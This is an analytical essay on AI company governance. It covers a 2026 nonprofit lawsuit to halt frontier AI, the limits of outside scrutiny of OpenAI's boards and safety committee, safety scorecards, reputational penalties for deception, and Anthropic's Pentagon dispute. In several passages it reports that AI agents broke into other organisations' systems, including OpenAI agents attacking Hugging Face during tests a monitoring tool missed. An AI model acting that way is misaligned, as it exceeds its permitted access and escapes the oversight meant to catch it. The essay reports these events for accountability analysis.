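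On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, both OpenAI organisations and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

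The complaint filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups uses company leaders' warnings as evidence. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and the insurance warning in Anthropic's registration statement.

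These plaintiffs argue that the warnings were true, whereas most suits over public statements allege that the statements were false. The plaintiffs write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," and conclude that the companies knew about the danger and continued anyway. A warning can therefore be evidence against the company that gave it, even if it was accurate and matched every governance document. But some of the quotations are weak evidence about current practice. Altman made his remark in the year OpenAI was founded, and an estimate that AI in general may go badly does not establish that a particular company is acting unlawfully.

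The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the plaintiffs call unlawful, including developing AI that improves itself and developing AGI or superintelligence. The day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

Private plaintiffs must first establish standing, the right to bring a case. Since 2004, they have been able to sue under this law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. Fearing human extinction or believing that a company is ignoring its mission does not count as such a loss. The attorney general does not have to meet this test.

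The four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms these models threaten. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it allowed a medical association to sue the insurer Aetna after the association's staff had spent time responding to an Aetna policy. Money or time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. The AI companies will probably argue that some of these groups campaign about technology anyway, so those groups diverted nothing. The plaintiffs may also have to connect their spending to each company separately.

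The groups would have had a harder time in federal court. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that doctors' groups opposed to an abortion drug could not gain standing to sue by spending money to campaign against its approval.

Even if the plaintiffs have standing, they would need to convince a judge to halt a whole industry. Private plaintiffs under the unfair competition law can obtain court orders and the return of money they lost, but not damages or civil penalties. The companies can point out that California's legislature chose in SB 53 to regulate the most advanced models rather than ban them. An order against a specific practice, such as running dangerous tests with internet access, would be much easier to justify and enforce.

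Customers may find it easier than nonprofits to establish standing. In September 2026, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, which they said reduced the value of their subscriptions. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. They may well lose, but paying subscribers can at least claim a specific financial loss. A company could thus be sued by customers for slowing down and by nonprofits for not stopping.

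## Judging from outside whether the oversight works

Regulators and stockholders can demand a company's internal records, but customers, journalists and most critics have to judge a board by what reaches the public. When Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, he wrote that the world should judge OpenAI, and every other developer, by "externally verifiable behavior and results". But boards do most of their work in private, and companies choose most of what outsiders see.

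### What an outsider can check

| What to look for | Where to find it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Dated versions of each policy | The company's website and web archives | Who proposed a change and who objected |
| Reports the company must publish | Its website and securities filings | Anything the board decided to leave out |
| Committee members and their staff | Announcements and job advertisements | The committee's mandate and how many hours it works |
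| Delayed releases | Court testimony and announcements | Delays that nobody mentioned |
| Corrections | The page that contained the error | Errors that nobody outside has noticed |
| Directors' business interests | Securities filings and court records | Minutes showing who left the room before a vote |

Sworn testimony and registration statements are much better evidence than a blog post announcing a committee. A witness can go to prison for lying under oath, and directors can lose money over a false registration statement, but a company can announce a committee and seldom convene it. Voluntary corrections are also informative. For example, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation of why its models had broken into other organisations' systems, even though that explanation had made it look better than OpenAI.

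A company's silence about delays is harder to interpret. Suppose a working committee delays at least one release in three years out of four, while a committee that exists only on paper never does. An outsider who considers the two equally likely hears of no delay for a year. If the company announced every delay, the outsider's estimate of the chance that the committee works would fall from 50% to 20%. If the company revealed its delays in only one year out of five, the estimate would fall only to 46%, and the outsider would have learned almost nothing. This is a good reason to make companies report how often a committee has used its powers, even if they can't say why.

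### OpenAI's first year under the restructuring agreements

Lawyers and policy staff from two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, signed Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review of OpenAI's first year after its restructuring. They want the nonprofit to have real power over the business, and Encode had supported Musk's attempt to block the restructuring in court. Still, in November 2025 Not For Private Gain called the final deal "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, though contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

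The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website marking the deal's first anniversary, is harsher. The critics who run it told California's attorney general in May that the board structure lacked sufficient safeguards for independent oversight, and they write that it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit. People who start from that view would probably give OpenAI a poor grade whatever it did, so the website is more useful for its facts than for its grades.

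Not For Private Gain rated 13 commitments as compliant or presumed compliant and three as potentially noncompliant: the mission-only rule on safety, the Group's duty to give the Foundation people and resources, and the requirement that most Group directors be independent. It rated the commitment to protect teenagers as partially compliant and could not determine whether the Group had set up its required committees. The remaining two commitments, a second Foundation-only director and the first annual report, were not due until late October.

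OpenAI met the first of those deadlines by appointing Christiano as a director on September 9. The *Report Card* suspects a public-relations move, since OpenAI was then facing an uproar over safety. The timing looks convenient, but a company that wanted only good publicity would hardly have chosen him, because on the day he joined he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Ten weeks later, the California Attorney General quoted the same words in the complaint against OpenAI, as a warning from current and former employees. The OpenAI Foundation also put Christiano on the Safety and Security Committee, so both Foundation-only directors now serve on it.

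Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee uses its power. He told the court on May 12, 2026, that the committee had formally requested two delays, that its requests for more data had held up other releases, and that management had not pushed back. As Not For Private Gain notes, the public does not know when or why the committee acted. OpenAI set up the committee in 2024, so one or both delays may predate the restructuring and therefore not be evidence about the first year after it. A delay also doesn't show whether the committee checks what OpenAI says about a model after approving its release.

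**Staff.** In the March *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) named five people the Foundation had hired for its grant programmes, finance and operations. Three had previously worked at OpenAI, and none had the job of overseeing the Group. Taylor described the Foundation's work as using AI to solve hard problems and preparing society for the challenges AI brings, and did not mention that it controls a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The Foundation's home page likewise presents three grant programmes. The Foundation was looking for an executive director in March and, according to Not For Private Gain, still had no chief executive in September.

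The committee may have help that outsiders cannot see, because the Group supplies staff under an agreement that is not public. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many people work for the committee and who decides their pay.

**Independent directors.** Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so by a narrow definition the Group easily has an independent majority. Not For Private Gain objects that most directors have business ties to the company. Vélez and Vince run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature on its website. Citing material from the Musk trial, the *Report Card* adds that about two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes. Altman's investments in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI totaled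 more than $2 billion.

The *Report Card* calls this a pattern of self-dealing. Its evidence shows that the interests exist, but not that anyone used their position to win a contract. A board can handle such a conflict properly if the director discloses the stake and leaves the decision to others, and only the minutes would show whether that happened. Even so, directors whose other companies benefit from OpenAI's growth have a reason not to question an optimistic public announcement.

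OpenAI promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year and update it if necessary. It has not published a new version or a record of a review, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff reviewed the text and left it unchanged or did not review it at all. A dated line at the top of the document would be enough to record a review.

The Group had published no annual report on its progress toward the mission by September 2026. The first was due by October 28, counting from the day the deal closed, and it is unclear whether OpenAI met that date. Not For Private Gain asked for the report to cover eight topics, including how the committee learned of the incidents before the Hugging Face attack, what resources the committee has, in specific numbers, and whether the Foundation's powers would survive a stock-market listing. OpenAI does not have to cover any of them. As The Fletcher School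 points out, the board of a public benefit corporation decides which benefits and harms to report.

The *Report Card* is least reliable on safety staff. It states that OpenAI removed safety from its mission and has "since" dissolved four safety teams. OpenAI closed two of the four, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, well before the restructuring, and it disputes that it disbanded a third, Preparedness. The website also lists providing the committee with staff as the Foundation's duty, but under the memorandum it is the Group's. Correcting these mistakes would not clear OpenAI's record, but a reader who relies on the summary would get the order of events wrong.

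OpenAI's best answer to complaints about secrecy is a pilot, announced on November 16, the day California sued, in which four research groups would work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and describes their task as an independent evaluation of model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot has rules on settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. These groups could discover that a monitoring tool is switched off, which no reader of OpenAI's website could. But because they are studying the models, they are unlikely to learn what the directors knew or did about it.

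### Scorecards that compare words with deeds

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues rated 16 companies on the promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The researchers turned eight commitments, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft, into a detailed rubric and awarded points for publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

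That last result shows the method's main weakness. A company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it, and on this rubric it would get the same zero as a company with none. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can score only what companies disclose, and they recommend that anyone who makes a public commitment also publish verifiable evidence of keeping it. That is sensible for most promises, but companies may do better to show evidence of their security to an auditor than to the public.

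The AI Safety Index comes from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on eight companies under 35 indicators, partly from a questionnaire sent to them, and a panel of outside experts assigned the grades. On a scale where an A is worth 4, the five American companies scored as follows.

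| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | D | 1.17 |
| Meta | D | 1.10 |

No company scored above a D on its plans for controlling AI far more capable than people. Experts can consider things a rubric misses, but their grades depend more on who sits on the panel. The differences at the top are also small. A reader could reasonably conclude that the first three companies disclose much more than the other two, but not that Anthropic is safer than OpenAI.

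The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from the Stanford research centre CRFM, is a narrower exercise that grades only transparency. It gave OpenAI zero for explaining how it acquires training data, although the company had listed public information, material from partners and contributions from users and trainers. The criterion covered only what methods a developer uses, so a company that described in detail how it had taken data without permission could presumably have earned the point.

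All three exercises therefore reward disclosure, which is useful but can differ widely from conduct. A developer that runs five safety tests and publishes them all will score higher than one that runs 100 and publishes none. Ratings also go out of date quickly. Less than a year after OpenAI topped the White House study, its agents attacked Hugging Face during tests that one of its main monitoring tools did not cover. No public document in 2025 could have shown the researchers which tests the tool would miss.

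Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, takes a different approach in a November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, which is generally critical of large technology companies. She compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose legal structures differ and, in OpenAI's case, have changed over time. She concludes that structure makes little difference because the enormous cost of training and running models pushes all three to put money first.

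This measures conduct more directly than counting published documents does, but three companies are a very small sample. OpenAI also changed its structure while training costs were rising sharply and competition was growing, so it is hard to tell which of these changed its behaviour. And a company that gives up revenue by quietly turning down a project leaves little public evidence. Lévesque's conclusion is a good default assumption, but one clear case of a company choosing the costlier option would show that it has exceptions.

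### Does a bad reputation punish companies?

Some people argue that outsiders need little access, because a company that misleads the public will lose customers, staff and investors when the truth comes out. Financial economists have measured this effect and found it very large for some kinds of deception.

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), by Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, examines 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. The fines averaged $23.5 million per company, far less than the loss in market value. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar when the news came out, plus another $3.08. The paper attributes 36 cents of the extra loss to expected legal penalties and $2.71 to lost reputation.

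The researchers counted as reputational any loss they could not explain in other ways, so their estimate may include the effects of other bad news. The sample also includes only companies that got caught. Even so, the loss is so much bigger than the fines that these problems probably do not change the main result.

In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied how share prices reacted to penalties imposed by Britain's financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange. British authorities usually announced a case only after they had decided on the penalty, so the share price reacted to a single, clear event. On average, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine, but it appeared only when the company had wronged its customers or investors. When the victims were third parties who did no business with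 the company, its share price did not fall and may even have risen slightly.

The British sample was small and covered only financial misconduct, but evidence from pollution cases is similar. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found in 2005 that American companies caught breaking environmental law lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so investors seemed to expect no further losses.

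A bad reputation hurts a company when the people it deals with respond by leaving, charging more or demanding guarantees. A customer cheated by a bank can move to another bank, but someone who lives downstream of a polluting factory usually buys nothing from it, so they have no business to withdraw.

Many of the worst harms from AI would fall on people in that position. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital, its patients may never have heard of the developer. Evidence from finance and pollution suggests that the developer could lose little beyond what courts and regulators make it pay, even if it had falsely assured the public that the model was safe. For such harms, most of the pressure on developers has to come from the law, and a board that waits for market pressure before correcting a statement may wait too long.

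An AI company's customers, however, may care about harm to strangers because it is evidence of how the product might behave for them. A business that read about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face could well worry about what the same agents might do in its own network. Other false claims deceive customers directly, such as a promise to parents that a chatbot is safe for teenagers. So reputation should arguably work better for AI than it does for pollution, at least while customers can switch to a competitor with a better record. Such a competitor was hard to find in 2026, when Anthropic, Google and Meta had all reported break-ins by their own models.

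Nobody has yet measured the effect for OpenAI as Karpoff and colleagues did, because OpenAI has no public share price. The $850 billion valuation reported in May predates the attack, so it can't be used to measure the effect.

Staff can punish a company quickly, but they do not always punish the party that misled someone. In 2024, OpenAI quickly released former employees from their non-disparagement promises, which suggests that it feared losing the trust of people it wanted to hire and keep. In 2023, though, most of its employees, who held shares in the company, sided with Altman against the board.

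### What it cost Anthropic to keep a public position

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest recent case of an AI company acting as it had said it would even though doing so hurt it. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon made a serious argument that elected officials and the law should decide what the armed forces do, and that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation.

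President Trump then issued an order to federal agencies, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk." *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

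The direct loss was small. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, or about 0.6% of the $33.2 billion in revenue that, according to Lévesque, the company reported for the first nine months of 2026. The indirect loss could be much larger, because the designation also affects businesses that sell to the Pentagon. In March Anthropic's chief financial officer told a court that the government's actions might reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The company was seeking an injunction, which gave it a strong incentive to estimate high, but it repeated the concern in its registration statement, where exaggeration would have put off investors. According to Nolan, it warned of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and said that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

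Consumers reacted in the opposite way. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart within days of Trump's order. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost at once, and many users and some employees objected. Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and public pressure led OpenAI to add explicit limits on domestic surveillance to the contract within about a week. It is not known whether the Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the contract. Not For Private Gain says the annual report should answer this question, among others.

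The dispute is hard to reconcile with the view that these companies always choose money. Anthropic could not have known in February that consumers would reward it for refusing, and it was risking its relationship with the most powerful customer in the country. But refusing may also have been good business in the long run, because a reputation for caution helps Anthropic recruit researchers and win corporate clients. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company keeps its word out of principle or because it expects to profit from being seen to do so. For the people relying on that word, the difference matters only when the two motives would lead the company to act differently.

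The case also shows that being consistent can hurt a company's reputation. The government objected to Anthropic because the company would not drop its public position, and some of its customers now have a reason to avoid it that is unrelated to the quality or safety of Claude. A board that wants to stand by a controversial commitment should therefore estimate beforehand how much harm a hostile government could do to the company, and decide how much it is willing to accept.

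Keeping one promise is also weak evidence that a company will keep its others. In the same week that Anthropic defied the Pentagon, it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy and gave up its commitment not to train models without adequate safeguards. It kept its limits on how customers may use its models but loosened those on how it develops them, where competitors were setting the pace. An outsider who wants to predict what Anthropic will do next has to check each commitment separately and ask who would put the company at a disadvantage for keeping it.
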